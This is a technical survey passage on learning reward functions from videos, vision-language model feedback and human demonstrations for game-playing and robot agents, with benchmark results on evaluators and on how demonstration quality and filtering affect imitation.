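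The agent therefore needed a way to recognise the same moment of the game in different footage. Aytar and colleagues trained an embedding, a network that turns an image into a list of numbers, on a task that needs no labels. Given two frames from one video, the network predicts how far apart they are by choosing among six intervals, the shortest being 0 frames and the longest 21–200. A similar task pairs a frame with a snippet of the soundtrack, since sounds in Atari games often mark a jump or a collected item. The agent receives no sound from the emulator, but training with sound still improved the image embedding.

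The embedding was tested by taking a frame from one video, finding its nearest match in another, and then searching the first video for the frame nearest to that match. The search came back to within one frame of its starting point in 44.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% using raw pixels, so the alignment is better but still far from exact.

The reward comes from a single video:

1. A program places a checkpoint every 16 frames along the embedded video.
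2. At each step, it compares the agent's embedded image with the next two checkpoints the agent has not yet reached.
3. The agent receives 0.5 if the match is close enough, and nothing otherwise.

A match is close enough when

$$\bar\phi(v_{\text{agent}}) \cdot \bar\phi(v_{\text{checkpoint}}) > 0.5$$

where $\bar\phi$ is the embedding, centred on zero and scaled to length 1. The product is then the cosine of the angle between the two lists, so the threshold corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees. Unrelated lists of this length are usually close to 90 degrees apart.

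With this reward and no game score, the agents exceeded human-level performance in all three games. Aytar and colleagues also tried a version of GAIL adapted to footage from a different source, but it made no progress with such long videos.

Each checkpoint gives a reward only once, so an agent cannot gain by stepping back and forth, as it could in the reward pits of Ibarz and colleagues. The checkpoints describe one route, so they suit games in which the player explores a fixed set of rooms. They would probably work less well in Breakout, because the ball's path depends on every earlier move and the agent would soon see screens that match no checkpoint.

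### Rewards from a video prediction model

Escontrela, Adeniji and colleagues (2023), in *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning*, drop the fixed route. Their method, VIPER, trains a network on many expert videos to predict the next frame, then rewards the agent when the next frame is one the network considers likely:

$$r_t = \ln p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{t-k}, \dots, x_t) + \beta\, r_t^{\text{expl}}$$

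Here $x_t$ is the frame at step $t$, $k$ is the number of earlier frames the network uses, and $r^{\text{expl}}$ is an exploration bonus. For Atari, VIPER compresses each frame into a 16 by 16 grid of codes, and a transformer assigns a probability to the codes of the next frame. The reward therefore depends on movement as well as appearance. Like GAIfO, VIPER compares successive frames instead of actions, but its network stays fixed while the agent learns, so there is no discriminator to keep in balance with the policy.

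The exploration bonus is necessary because the most likely sequence can be very different from a typical one. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time. In 1,000 flips, a typical sequence has 600 heads and a log-probability of −673. A sequence of 1,000 heads has a log-probability of −511, so an agent that maximised likelihood alone would choose all heads. The exploration bonus rewards variety, which brings the agent closer to the full range of expert behaviour.

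Escontrela and colleagues tested VIPER on 28 image-based tasks: 15 from the DeepMind Control Suite, seven Atari games and six robot arm tasks. The Atari videos showed the best 100 of 1,000 episodes by agents trained on the real score. VIPER came close to those agents in Atari and beat an adversarial method that also learned from video without actions. In the robot tasks, it did better than agents trained on the task's own reward, which arrives only after a long series of correct actions.

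Two problems show that a likely frame is not always a good one. The opponent never scores in the expert videos of Pong, so as soon as it won a point against the agent, the scoreboard showed a score the network had not been trained on, and the agent began to play erratically. Masking the scoreboard made the agent more stable. In the robot tasks, the network gave high scores to an arm that did not move, because a still scene is easy to predict. Escontrela and colleagues fixed this by training on every fourth frame, so that the expert's arm moved visibly between frames.

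### Treating later frames as better

Another way to discourage standing still is to reward progress explicitly. *Rank2Reward* (2024) takes pairs of frames from successful videos, treats the later frame in each pair as preferred, and fits a score to these preferences with the Bradley–Terry model. It does this because an optimal policy gets steadily closer to its goal, so the value of its state rises with time. T-REX's rule about starting times also favours later parts of a video. A score trained only on successful videos may be wrong about anything they do not contain, so *Rank2Reward* combines it with adversarial imitation, which lowers the reward for behaviour unlike the demonstrations.

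Other methods label each frame with the number of frames left until the end of the video. Verghese and Atkeson (2026), in *Human Preference Modeling Using Visual Motion Prediction Improves Robot Skill Learning*, object that people in ordinary videos hesitate or break off to do something else. Suppose opening a microwave takes someone 100 frames of movement, but they also pause for 60 frames halfway through. The pause adds 60 to the label of every earlier frame, so the scene just before it is labelled as 110 frames from the goal and the scene just after it as 50, although nothing in the kitchen has changed.

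Ranking frames instead of counting them doesn't solve this, because the frames within a pause still have an order. Retries cause a similar problem. If a demonstrator drops a cup and picks it up again, nearly the same image appears twice in the video, and the label marks the second as better. Permanent loss of progress is a worse problem because successful videos contain no examples of it, so a network trained on them may not learn to lower its score when a robot knocks over what it has just built.

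Verghese and Atkeson train a network on human videos to predict how points on the relevant objects will move between two frames, instead of estimating how far away the goal is. The robot's reward is the cosine of the angle between the predicted and actual movement, or zero if the cosine is negative. A hesitation therefore affects only the frames in which it happens. The network still receives the fraction of the episode that has passed, so it makes some assumptions about time.

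A robot that started from ten demonstrations raised its success rate by more than 30% in an hour of practice with this reward. In simulation and on the real robot, the reward matched or beat VIP, an earlier method based on the time left to the goal.

### Similarity to a text or a demonstration

All these methods train a network on videos of the task or closely related ones. A pretrained model such as CLIP can provide a reward without any such training. CLIP learned from captioned pictures to place images and text in the same space of embeddings. VLM-RM, introduced in 2024, uses the match between the camera image $o_t$ and a description of the goal $l$ as the reward:

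$$r_t = \frac{F_L(l) \cdot F_I(o_t)}{\lVert F_L(l)\rVert \, \lVert F_I(o_t)\rVert}$$

where $F_L$ and $F_I$ are the networks for language and images. If the text has the embedding $(0.6, 0.8)$ and two images have the embeddings $(0.8, 0.6)$ and $(1, 0)$, the rewards are 0.96 and 0.6. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers, but the calculation is the same.

How well CLIP works as a reward depends heavily on the task. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, tested how often CLIP preferred the better of two images, using 100 comparisons for each of ten tasks. Its accuracy averaged 51%, about the same as guessing. In a task where a robot arm opens a drawer, it preferred the better image only 7% of the time. Agents trained with CLIP similarity as the reward still succeeded in every test episode of three of the ten tasks, but they never succeeded in a task that required carrying a glass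 of water.

RoboCLIP (2023) compares a video of the robot's attempt with a demonstration. This avoids describing the task in words, but the method compares the attempt as a whole. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *RARM* that RoboCLIP and a reward based on optimal transport both struggled on long robot tasks. They attribute this to attempts that differ from the demonstration in speed or include pauses and corrections.

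RARM uses similarity only to locate the robot's progress. It compares the last five frames with every part of one demonstration, finds the best match, and gives a reward of 1 if that match is confident and further along than any earlier one. This works much like the YouTube checkpoints, but the robot can move at its own speed and skip parts of the demonstration.

On a real robot, Yang and colleagues started from a pretrained policy and allowed 30 practice attempts. With RARM, the robot then picked up an eraser in 17 of 30 tests, compared with 9 when it practised with only a success signal. When passing an object between two arms, it succeeded 14 times with RARM and 5 times with the success signal alone. However, the rule withholds reward after a mistake but never subtracts any, so the robot is not penalised for undoing earlier progress.

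### Preference labels from vision-language models

Generative vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words, can compare images more accurately than CLIP. They are too slow and expensive to consult at every step of training. RL-VLM-F, introduced in 2024, therefore uses one in place of the human labeller and transfers its judgments to a small reward network:

1. A program picks two images at random from the agent's past experience.
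2. The vision-language model receives both images with a description of the goal, and writes an analysis of them.
3. A second query asks it to choose the better image on the basis of that analysis. The program discards the pair if the model has no preference.
4. The reward network trains on the choices with the Bradley–Terry loss, and the policy trains on the reward network's output.

The rest is the same labelling and training loop that Christiano and colleagues used with human labellers. The main difference is that the labels compare single images instead of clips, because vision-language models are less reliable with several images or video.

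Chen and colleagues measured the label accuracy of several models from 2024 and 2025 on the same ten tasks. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 82%, with a range of 70% to 91%. GPT-4.1 nano averaged 68%, and the open model Gemma 3 12B averaged 51%. Even the best model was wrong 18% of the time on average, while the people who labelled Atari clips for Ibarz and colleagues were wrong 5% to 10% of the time.

A single score per image cannot express every task, even if the labels are accurate. Suppose an agent has to keep moving clockwise around a loop through A, B and C. For the score $r$ to increase with each step, it would have to satisfy $r(A) < r(B) < r(C) < r(A)$, which is impossible. Chen and colleagues tested such a loop, and an agent with one score per image failed to learn.

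VLM-AR3L therefore trains another network on the same labels to compare the current image with one from a few steps earlier. This comparison outputs 1 for a confident improvement, −1 for a confident decline and 0 otherwise. VLM-AR3L runs the network on the two images in both orders and requires the results to agree. The agent's reward is a weighted average of this output and the ordinary score.

On six simpler tasks, including the drawer, both RL-VLM-F and VLM-AR3L reached a success rate of 100%. The four Minecraft tasks separated them:

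| Reward | Fight a spider | Milk a cow | Shear a sheep | Hunt a cow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP similarity | 59% | 37% | 40% | 2% |
| RL-VLM-F | 53% | 50% | 47% | 29% |
| VLM-AR3L | 85% | 95% | 70% | 52% |
| Detailed hand-written reward | 99% | 38% | 67% | 58% |

These figures come from three training runs per task and five episodes per run, played by the best saved version of each agent. Choosing the best version requires the true success rate, which an experiment without a hand-written reward would not have. The large gain in milking a cow is hard to explain by chance, but chance could easily explain the differences of a few points.

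### Ranking several images at once

A vision-language model can rank several images in one query without fatigue. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (Katkuri, Kawada and Wachs, 2026) had GPT-5.6 Luna rank three, four or five images at a time and trained the reward on the whole ranking with the Plackett–Luce model. Like LEOPARD's loss, this model treats a ranking as a series of choices of the best remaining image and multiplies their probabilities. For three images with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of choosing the top image first is 0.665 and the probability of choosing the middle one next is 0.731, so the full ranking has probability $0.665 \times 0.731 = 0.486$.

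The table shows success rates on three simulated robot tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Training signal | Open a drawer | Close a door | Press a button |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rankings of three | 74% | 40% | 22% |
| Rankings of four | 86% | 48% | 41% |
| Rankings of five | 81% | 54% | 26% |
| Pairs, one query each | 89% | 39% | 38% |
| RL-VLM-F, two queries per pair | 92% | 39% | 28% |
| True reward | 86% | 100% | 88% |

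No type of label was consistently best. Katkuri and colleagues also split the rankings into pairs and trained on those with the Bradley–Terry loss. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between this and training on whole rankings.

The gap between all the labels and the true reward is much larger. In the door and button tasks, policies trained with the best ranking size succeeded only about half as often as those trained with the true reward. The conditions were also favourable, since Katkuri and colleagues chose tasks whose outcome is easy to see, positioned the camera to suit each task and made the robot transparent so that it did not block the view. An open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, produced no successful policies in their preliminary tests.

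Rankings can reduce the number of queries but make results less reliable. RL-VLM-F used 1,456 queries per run. A version that ranked three images once per round used 182 and opened the drawer in 49% of tests, ranging from 0% to 85% across runs.

Another way to reduce queries is to use labels based on image–text similarity wherever they seem reliable. *Reducing Oracle Feedback with Vision-Language Embeddings for Preference-Based RL* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) labels every pair of clips this way and measures how much each label disagrees with the current reward model. For a clear preference, this measure equals the Bradley–Terry loss on the label. The method keeps labels with low disagreement, reverses those with very high disagreement, and sends some of the rest to a more accurate judge, which can be a person or a large model.

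On robot arm tasks, this approach matched PEBBLE, the standard preference-learning method, with 50% to 80% fewer labels from the accurate judge. Those labels also fine-tune the similarity model. Reusing the tuned model on related tasks raised the total reduction in labels to between 75% and 90%.

### Evaluators trained on robot data

General vision-language models are trained on few examples of robots failing at tasks. Several groups have therefore trained evaluators on large collections of robot recordings, so that one network can assess many tasks, given a description of each.

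Most recordings show success, so training a reward model requires other sources of bad examples. ReWiND (2025) plays successful videos backwards, so the attempts appear to lose progress. RoboReward (2026) cuts videos short, pairs them with the wrong instruction and adds real failures, then learns to grade each attempt from 1 to 5. Robometer (2026) uses more than a million recordings from 21 types of robot, including failed and mediocre attempts. It estimates progress and success at every frame and learns which of two attempts is better.

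Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained their evaluator on about 3,400 hours of robot, simulated and human video covering more than 350 tasks. People marked the key steps in each recording, and every step counts for the same share of progress however long it takes. The evaluator receives a "before" and an "after" image with pictures of the start and the goal, and predicts a number called a hop. If $\Phi$ is progress from 0 to 1, the hop is

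$$H = \begin{cases} \dfrac{\Phi_{\text{after}} - \Phi_{\text{before}}}{1 - \Phi_{\text{before}}} & \text{if progress rises} \\[2ex] \dfrac{\Phi_{\text{after}} - \Phi_{\text{before}}}{\Phi_{\text{before}}} & \text{if progress falls} \end{cases}$$

A rise from 0.4 to 0.7 covers half of the remaining distance, so the hop is 0.5. A fall from 0.7 to 0.4 is a hop of −0.43. Chaining hops always keeps the estimate between 0 and 1, whereas small errors in plain differences can easily add up and push it outside that range. Robo-Dopamine also estimates progress directly from the start image and from the goal image, and averages these two estimates with the chained one.

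Tan and colleagues adapted the evaluator to a new task with one demonstration, then raised a robot's success rate from near zero to 95% in about 150 practice attempts, which took roughly an hour. Their reward uses the change in progress as a shaping term, like the terms with $h$ in AIRL, so the best policy stays the same.

Its negative hops come from expert recordings played in reverse. These show, for example, the hand putting a cup neatly back where it came from, so an evaluator trained on them may not recognise a real mistake, such as the cup falling and rolling away.

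Yang and colleagues compared evaluators on one successful and one failed attempt at folding cloth. For each evaluator, they gave an attempt a point every time its estimated progress reached a new high, then divided the failed attempt's points by the successful one's. The ratio was 0.88 for Robometer, 0.84 for Robo-Dopamine and 0.97 for GVL, which uses a vision-language model to estimate progress from shuffled frames. RARM's ratio was 0.50. Without its confidence check, the ratio rose to about 1.89, so the failed attempt earned more points than the successful one. A single pair of attempts is weak evidence about averages, but it shows how much these methods can reward failures that look plausible.

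*Dream2Reward* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) addresses such failures by judging movement instead of position. Its network learns from successful recordings to predict how the scene's image features should change over the next half second. The reward compares the predicted and actual changes in direction and size. A change in the right direction but twice as large as predicted receives 0.35, one of the right size in the opposite direction receives −1, and a stalled robot receives about −0.3.

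One comparison of evaluators used 400 real attempts, 166 of them failures, and measured how often a successful attempt had a higher average reward than a failed one. The rate was 95% for Dream2Reward, 93% for Robometer and 41% for Robo-Dopamine, which is worse than guessing. However, 200 of the 234 successes were human demonstrations, while all the failures came from a trained policy. An evaluator could therefore do well by detecting differences between human demonstrations and the policy's attempts.

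Zhang and colleagues also trained simulated robots to close a drawer and a microwave. Agents trained on their reward almost always succeeded, while those trained on Robo-Dopamine's reward learned neither task. This result is compatible with the 95% that Tan and colleagues report, because the conditions differed. Robo-Dopamine normally combines several camera views, but here it had only one. The agents also received its progress estimate as the reward at every step, instead of the change in progress. This favours staying in any state that looks nearly finished.

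### RRM-Bench-1K

These disagreements are hard to settle when each group tests its own evaluator on its own tasks. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 114 methods in November 2026 and tested 27 evaluators on the same data. Its benchmark, RRM-Bench-1K, has 1,117 videos of real robots carrying out 52 tasks under the control of learned policies, so the failures are natural. Annotators marked which parts of the task were complete at each moment and whether each camera showed enough to judge.

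Four groups of videos, called contrast suites, separate success from the cues that usually come with it:

| Suite | What an evaluator has to check | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | Whether the movement had its effect | The robot wipes a table with an empty gripper |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | Whether the object, place and order are right | The robot puts a product in the wrong basket |
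| Persistence/Reversal | Whether an earlier success still holds | The robot shelves a book, then knocks the shelf over |
| Visibility | Whether the camera shows the deciding moment | A wrist camera misses where the object lands |

The best evaluators rank whole attempts well. In 28 tasks where attempts differed in how much they completed, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt 85% of the time, compared with 44% for random choice. When Liang and colleagues kept the top tenth of all attempts by final score, all of those chosen using Robometer's scores were fully complete, compared with 93% for RoboReward and 47% for random selection.

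Evaluators differ widely in how often they score a failed attempt as if it had succeeded. Liang and colleagues tested this on 34 failed attempts from the Action–Effect and Semantic/Ordered Constraint suites. The share that received a final score typical of a completed attempt was 6% for GPT-6.1 Sol, 9% for Robometer, and 56% for the smallest version of Robo-Dopamine.

**Moment-to-moment scores.** A reward for training must also fall when the robot loses progress, and no evaluator's score did so reliably. In the table, "order in time" is the correlation between score and elapsed time in successful attempts. "Final ranking" measures agreement with the true completion of each attempt. "Detected falls" is the F1 score for detecting drops in progress, which is high only if an evaluator finds most drops and raises few false alarms.

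| Evaluator | Order in time | Final ranking | Detected falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time alone | 1.000 | 0 | 0 |
| RoboReward | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 |
| Robometer | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 |
| Robo-Dopamine 2.0, 8B | 0.605 | 0.280 | 0.226 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 |

Scoring progress rewards on temporal order is a common but weak test, because a clock that ignores the video gets a perfect score (first row). The 0.953 that Tan and colleagues report on a similar measure is therefore not evidence that their evaluator detects mistakes. Liang and colleagues tested 27 evaluators on 131 attempts that lost progress or ended incomplete, and 17 of the evaluators followed elapsed time more closely than the state of the task in most cases.

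Dropped objects are much easier to detect than misplaced ones. General vision-language models detected drops far more often than their overall rate of predicting a decline in progress would suggest. When a robot put an object in the wrong place, models that received the whole video detected the mistake at most 6% of the time, and models that compared pairs of images detected it 4% to 35% of the time. A drop looks like a setback, but a misplaced object looks like progress unless it is checked against the instruction. Robometer detected 55% of the cases in which a robot lost progress it had made, and RoboReward detected none, but these cases come from only seven attempts.

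How much this matters depends on how the score is used. Picking the best of several attempts or filtering a dataset requires only a good final ranking, which RoboReward provides despite missing almost every fall. But an agent trained on the score at every step will learn to reach situations where the score is wrong.

**Missing views.** Hiding the deciding moment lowered the accuracy of 24 of the 26 evaluators compared, and none could report that it lacked the evidence to judge. The test partly explains this result, because its instructions for comparing pairs required a choice between progress and decline. The general models might do better if they could abstain. Still, on 22 videos that did not show the task at all, six of the seven general models answered "progress" for 55% to 99% of the pairs.

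Evaluators that take each camera view as a separate input did better with additional cameras. All four versions of Robo-Dopamine improved, and they did better with a poor main view and two other synchronised views than with a single good view. Their judgments still changed when Liang and colleagues swapped which camera counted as the main one.

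## Judging the demonstrator and the effect of quality

Most of the methods described so far learn from recordings of someone doing the task, so their results depend on how good the recordings are. "Good" can mean four different things, and a recording can be good in one sense but not in another.

| Meaning of quality | What to check | Methods that depend on it most |
|---|---|---|
| High return | Does the demonstrator do well at the task? | Cloning, GAIL and similar methods, checkpoint rewards |
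| Consistency | Does the demonstrator act alike in similar situations? | Cloning |
| Coverage | Do the recordings include the situations the agent will meet? | Cloning, rewards learned from a fixed set of recordings |
| Visibility | Can the learner observe what the demonstrator reacted to? | All methods, especially those that copy actions |

The demonstrator's return limits how well an imitator can perform. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a performance ceiling, because a method that doesn't account for the expert's mistakes will copy them. T-REX instead needs demonstrations of varying quality, ranked correctly. The condition that Brown, Goo and Niekum derived for D-REX is easier to meet when the demonstrator is weak.

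Two demonstrators with the same return can differ in consistency. Suppose one driver always passes a parked car on the left, and another passes it on either side equally often. Both drive perfectly, but a clone of the second driver will steer straight into the car if it minimises mean squared steering error, because it averages the left and right turns.

A flawless demonstrator can also provide poor coverage, since the recordings never show how to recover from a mistake. This matters less for GAIL or SQIL, whose agents can learn to recover by practising. A reward network also needs variety, because it has to learn what bad situations look like.

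### When the learner cannot see what the demonstrator saw

*Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) describes the visibility problem for robots that learn from a better-informed teacher, which is that two situations can look the same to the student but require different actions. If the demonstrator uses a sound to choose which of two doors to open, and the learner receives only images, the best possible clone picks the right door half the time, even if the demonstrator always picks correctly.

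This shortfall is called the imitation gap. *Racing the Clock* (2026) measures it by averaging the expert's actions over everything the student cannot observe. It also notes that a high-performing expert may not be the best teacher for a student with partial information.

*RAIL* (2026) tested how much of the problem comes from missing information. Cloning, DAgger and two newer methods had failed on four tasks in which the teacher observed more than the student. The researchers then repeated the training with matched information. In three tasks, the student received the teacher's observations. In the fourth, it received stacked, unmasked camera images, while the teacher kept its exact measurements. All four methods matched or came close to the teacher in every task, so images were sufficient in the fourth task once they showed what the teacher was reacting to.

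### Demonstrations from poor to better

Brown and colleagues varied the quality of T-REX's demonstrations on three simulated robots that have to run forward as fast as possible. They trained a PPO agent on the true reward for 500 steps, saved a copy every five steps, and recorded one trajectory per copy. Stage 1 used only the worst trajectories as demonstrations, and later stages added better ones. The networks received state vectors, such as joint positions, so these results do not cover images.

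The table shows the distance travelled. "Time order" means that T-REX ranked the trajectories by when the agent produced them instead of by their true returns. BCO stands for behavioural cloning from observation.

| Robot and stage | Trajectories | Best demonstration | T-REX | T-REX, time order | BCO | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah 1 | 9 | 12.5 | 46.9 | 51.4 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| HalfCheetah 2 | 12 | 45.0 | 61.6 | 54.9 | 23.6 | 8.4 |
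| HalfCheetah 3 | 24 | 89.9 | 143.4 | 154.7 | 57.1 | 26.3 |
| Hopper 1 | 9 | 3.7 | 15.1 | 10.7 | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| Hopper 2 | 12 | 5.4 | 10.1 | 11.4 | 4.4 | 11.0 |
| Hopper 3 | 18 | 8.0 | 15.8 | 11.2 | 4.6 | 12.6 |
| Ant 1 | 12 | 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Ant 2 | 40 | 54.6 | 7.3 | 1.3 | 26.6 | 5.8 |

In HalfCheetah, T-REX beat the best demonstration by the largest factor in stage 1, but its agent travelled three times as far when trained on stage 3 demonstrations as on stage 1 demonstrations. The stage 1 demonstrators crawled, and the agent learned to crawl faster. It learned to run well only when trained on demonstrators that were beginning to run. An agent trained on the true reward reached 199.1.

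Hopper shows no such trend. T-REX reached 15.1 using only the worst nine trajectories, close to the 15.9 reached with the true reward. In Ant, much better demonstrations barely helped. The best stage 2 demonstration travelled 54.6, but T-REX travelled only 7.3 because the learned reward matched the true one less closely. The stages also differ in the number of trajectories, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of quality.

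Time order worked better than the true ranking in four of the eight cases. Brown and colleagues write that it also beat BCO and GAIL in every case except Ant stage 2, but GAIL did better in Hopper stage 3 by their own figures. The approach suits an agent that improves steadily, but a person who already knows the task may not get better from one recording to the next.

Brown and colleagues tested the effect of wrong rankings by taking the true order of the stage 1 Hopper trajectories and repeatedly swapping neighbours, with nine trials per noise level. T-REX tolerated 15% wrong pairs, or about five of the 36 pairs that nine trajectories form. Swapping neighbours is a mild test, because it mostly confuses trajectories of similar quality.

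### Novice players and paid judges

Brown and colleagues also tested T-REX on human demonstrations of Atari games. For each game, they took 12 recordings from the Atari Grand Challenge dataset, all with different scores, and ranked them by score.

| Game | Average novice | Best novice | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 1,275.0 | 2,600 | 0.0 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 818.3 | 1,360 | 550.7 |
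| Q\*bert | 439.6 | 875 | 6,869.2 |
| Space Invaders | 290.0 | 470 | 1,092.0 |
| Video Pinball | 2,864.3 | 4,210 | 20,000.2 |

T-REX beat the best novice in three of the five games. The Video Pinball result is less impressive than it looks because random play averaged 22,622 in tests by Kanervisto and colleagues, though their set-up was different. Space Invaders is better evidence because random play scores only about 160. The two failures were in games that require navigating a maze while pursuing several goals, as in Hero.

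In those tests the ranking was always correct. To test human rankings, Brown and colleagues showed paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk pairs of the original agent-played games, with a short description of each game's goal. Six workers judged each pair, and the majority decided the label. The researchers excluded pairs that tied or for which "not sure" was the most common answer, so between 54 and 59 of the 66 pairs remained.

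| Game | Correct labels | Best demonstration | T-REX, workers' labels | T-REX, true ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 63.0% | 1,332 | 3,457.2 | 3,335.7 |
| Breakout | 88.1% | 32 | 253.2 | 221.3 |
| Enduro | 58.6% | 84 | 0.03 | 586.8 |
| Hero | 77.6% | 13,235 | 2.5 | 0 |
| Pong | 79.6% | −6 | −13.0 | −2.0 |
| Q\*bert | 75.9% | 800 | 66,082 | 32,345.8 |
| Seaquest | 80.4% | 600 | 655.3 | 747.3 |
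| Space Invaders | 84.7% | 600 | 1,005.3 | 1,032.5 |

T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games. In the main text of the paper, label accuracy ranges from 63% to 88%, but this range makes the labels look more reliable than they were because it leaves out Enduro. The appendix lists 58.6% for that game, where the agent learned nothing.

Label accuracy alone does not explain these scores. The labels were similarly accurate in Beam Rider (34 correct, 20 wrong) and Enduro (34 correct, 24 wrong), yet T-REX did as well in Beam Rider as it did with a perfect ranking. This is probably because T-REX's rewards are always positive, which favours staying alive. In the D-REX experiments, rewarding survival alone worked well in Beam Rider but not in Enduro. The results in Breakout, Seaquest and Space Invaders are more convincing because rewarding survival alone produced much lower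 scores there.

These scores are again the best of three training runs. But Brown and colleagues expect the labels to be worse than labels from a demonstrator would be, since some workers may have clicked at random.

### Good demonstrators who did not help

T-REX uses demonstrations only to learn a reward. The agents of Ibarz and colleagues also imitate the demonstrator throughout training, so a weak demonstrator can harm them more. This is why demonstrations hurt performance in Enduro, where the demonstrator averaged only 641 points and additional labels raised the agent's score only in the runs without demonstrations. Automatic labels also hurt performance in Breakout.

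As a remedy, Ibarz and colleagues tried imitating less as training went on, by gradually removing the margin loss, which favours the demonstrator's actions. The score rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the demonstrations. The right schedule therefore depends on how good the demonstrator is, which an experimenter without access to the score has to judge by watching.

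Demonstrations with a high return do not always help the agent. In Seaquest, the tester averaged 74,374 points, but Ibarz and colleagues think the demonstrations may have been harmful. The agent never learned to surface for air, so it could not make use of the tester's long games.

In games that are hard to explore, demonstrations seem to help mainly through the parts of the game they cover, which would explain why a fifth of them was enough for a significant gain. In Montezuma's Revenge, the tester's five recordings all scored between 32,300 and 34,900, so the later ones probably repeat much of the same route.

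### Operators of mixed skill

When several people record demonstrations, someone has to decide whose to keep. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues studied this with remotely controlled robot arms in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* (2021). Six operators, two experienced ("better"), two adequate ("okay") and two inexperienced ("worse"), each recorded 50 demonstrations per task. For comparison, one experienced operator recorded 200 per task. The data set, robomimic, has become a standard test.

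The table gives success rates for two simulated tasks, moving a can to a bin and fitting a square nut onto a rod. Plain cloning uses only the current observation, while recurrent cloning also has a memory of earlier ones. The policies received object positions rather than images.

| Training data | Demonstrations | Can, plain | Can, recurrent | Square, plain | Square, recurrent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
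| Worse | 100 | 56.7% | 92.0% | 22.0% | 39.3% |
| Okay | 100 | 72.0% | 95.3% | 27.3% | 45.3% |
| Better | 100 | 83.3% | 99.3% | 58.7% | 66.0% |
| Worse and okay | 200 | 74.7% | 98.7% | 28.7% | 55.3% |
| Worse and better | 200 | 76.0% | 100.0% | 46.7% | 73.3% |
| Okay and better | 200 | 90.7% | 100.0% | 56.7% | 74.0% |
| One experienced operator | 200 | 95.3% | 100.0% | 78.7% | 84.0% |

Whether to discard the worse operators' demonstrations depends on the policy. On the nut task, adding them to the better operators' lowered the success rate of plain cloning from 58.7% to 46.7% but raised that of recurrent cloning from 66.0% to 73.3%. People act partly on what they have just done, so their actions may look inconsistent unless the policy has some history as well as the current observation. A recurrent policy has that history, so it can use the extra coverage with less harm from the inconsistency.

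Mandlekar and colleagues did not repeat the skill comparison with images, but they compared the 200 demonstrations by one operator with all 300 by the mixed group. With images and recurrent cloning, the single operator's smaller dataset gave better results, 82.0% against 76.7% on the nut task and 72.0% against 42.0% on a task in which two arms pass a hammer.

In a diagnostic test, knowing which attempts succeeded did not help two standard offline reinforcement learning algorithms outperform recurrent cloning. One operator recorded 100 successful attempts and 100 in which the arm threw the can out of the bin. The two algorithms, which received a signal for success, reached success rates of 45% and 6%. Recurrent cloning, which copied good and bad attempts alike, reached 70%.

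### Automatic filtering

Many metrics are meant to find bad demonstrations automatically. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (Bedi, 2026) compared seven of them on a simple simulated task in which an arm carries an object to a goal. Bedi damaged 40% of the demonstrations in known ways, filtered the data with each metric, and cloned a policy from 150 of the remaining demonstrations.

Some of the damage was subtle, such as shaky movements or a recording that stopped early. A separate experiment used structural damage, in which the gripper opened while carrying the object. Detection is the probability that a metric scores a random clean demonstration above a random damaged one, so guessing gives 0.5.

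| Metric | Subtle: detection | Subtle: policy success | Structural: detection | Structural: policy success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filtering | – | 55.3% | – | 36.0% |
| Outliers in action statistics | 0.97 | 71.3% | 0.54 | 35.3% |
| Distance to similar trajectories | 0.87 | – | 0.86 | 48.0% |
| Agreement with average trajectory | 0.53 | – | 0.76 | 37.3% |
| Length | 0.63 | 56.7% | 0.50 | 38.7% |
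| Smoothness | 0.48 | 70.0% | 0.24 | 27.3% |
| Variation in actions | 0.00 | 41.3% | 0.47 | 30.7% |
| Combined action score | 0.00 | 56.0% | 0.29 | 32.0% |
| Perfect filter | – | 72.0% | – | 62.7% |

Metrics that use only the actions could not detect the structural fault, because dropping an object can be a smooth movement. The fault appears in the paths of the arm and object. Comparing each trajectory with its nearest neighbours closed 12 points (45%) of the 27-point gap to a perfect filter, although the paper describes this as a third. Measuring each trajectory's agreement with the average detected the fault nearly as well but hardly improved the policy.

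The experiment used three training runs per condition, and success rates for subtle damage varied by up to 20 points between runs. The policies received a noisy estimate of the object's position instead of images. Bedi also chose the structural fault so that it would not show in the action statistics, which partly explains why those metrics failed.

Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, repeated the structural test in a more realistic simulator, where five metrics detected the damage perfectly just by responding to length. Successful attempts ended after about 325 steps, while damaged ones ran to the limit of 500. When Bedi cut every recording to 324 steps, the outlier metric's score fell from 1.00 to 0.44.

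After this correction, a metric's detection score had almost no relation to the success of the resulting policy. A metric based on when the gripper opened had the highest detection score, 0.80, but led to a policy that succeeded in only 13.3% of attempts. A metric based on agreement with the average clean trajectory scored 0.64 and led to a policy that succeeded in 90.0%. That second metric requires demonstrations already known to be clean, which a practitioner may not have.

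The design also makes these numbers hard to interpret. Only 16 of the 80 demonstrations were clean, and each filter kept 60, so even a perfect ranking would have left 44 damaged ones in the training data. The policies must have differed largely because the filters kept different damaged demonstrations. Bedi's advice to judge a filter by the policy it produces is sound, but the experiment is weak evidence for any particular filter.

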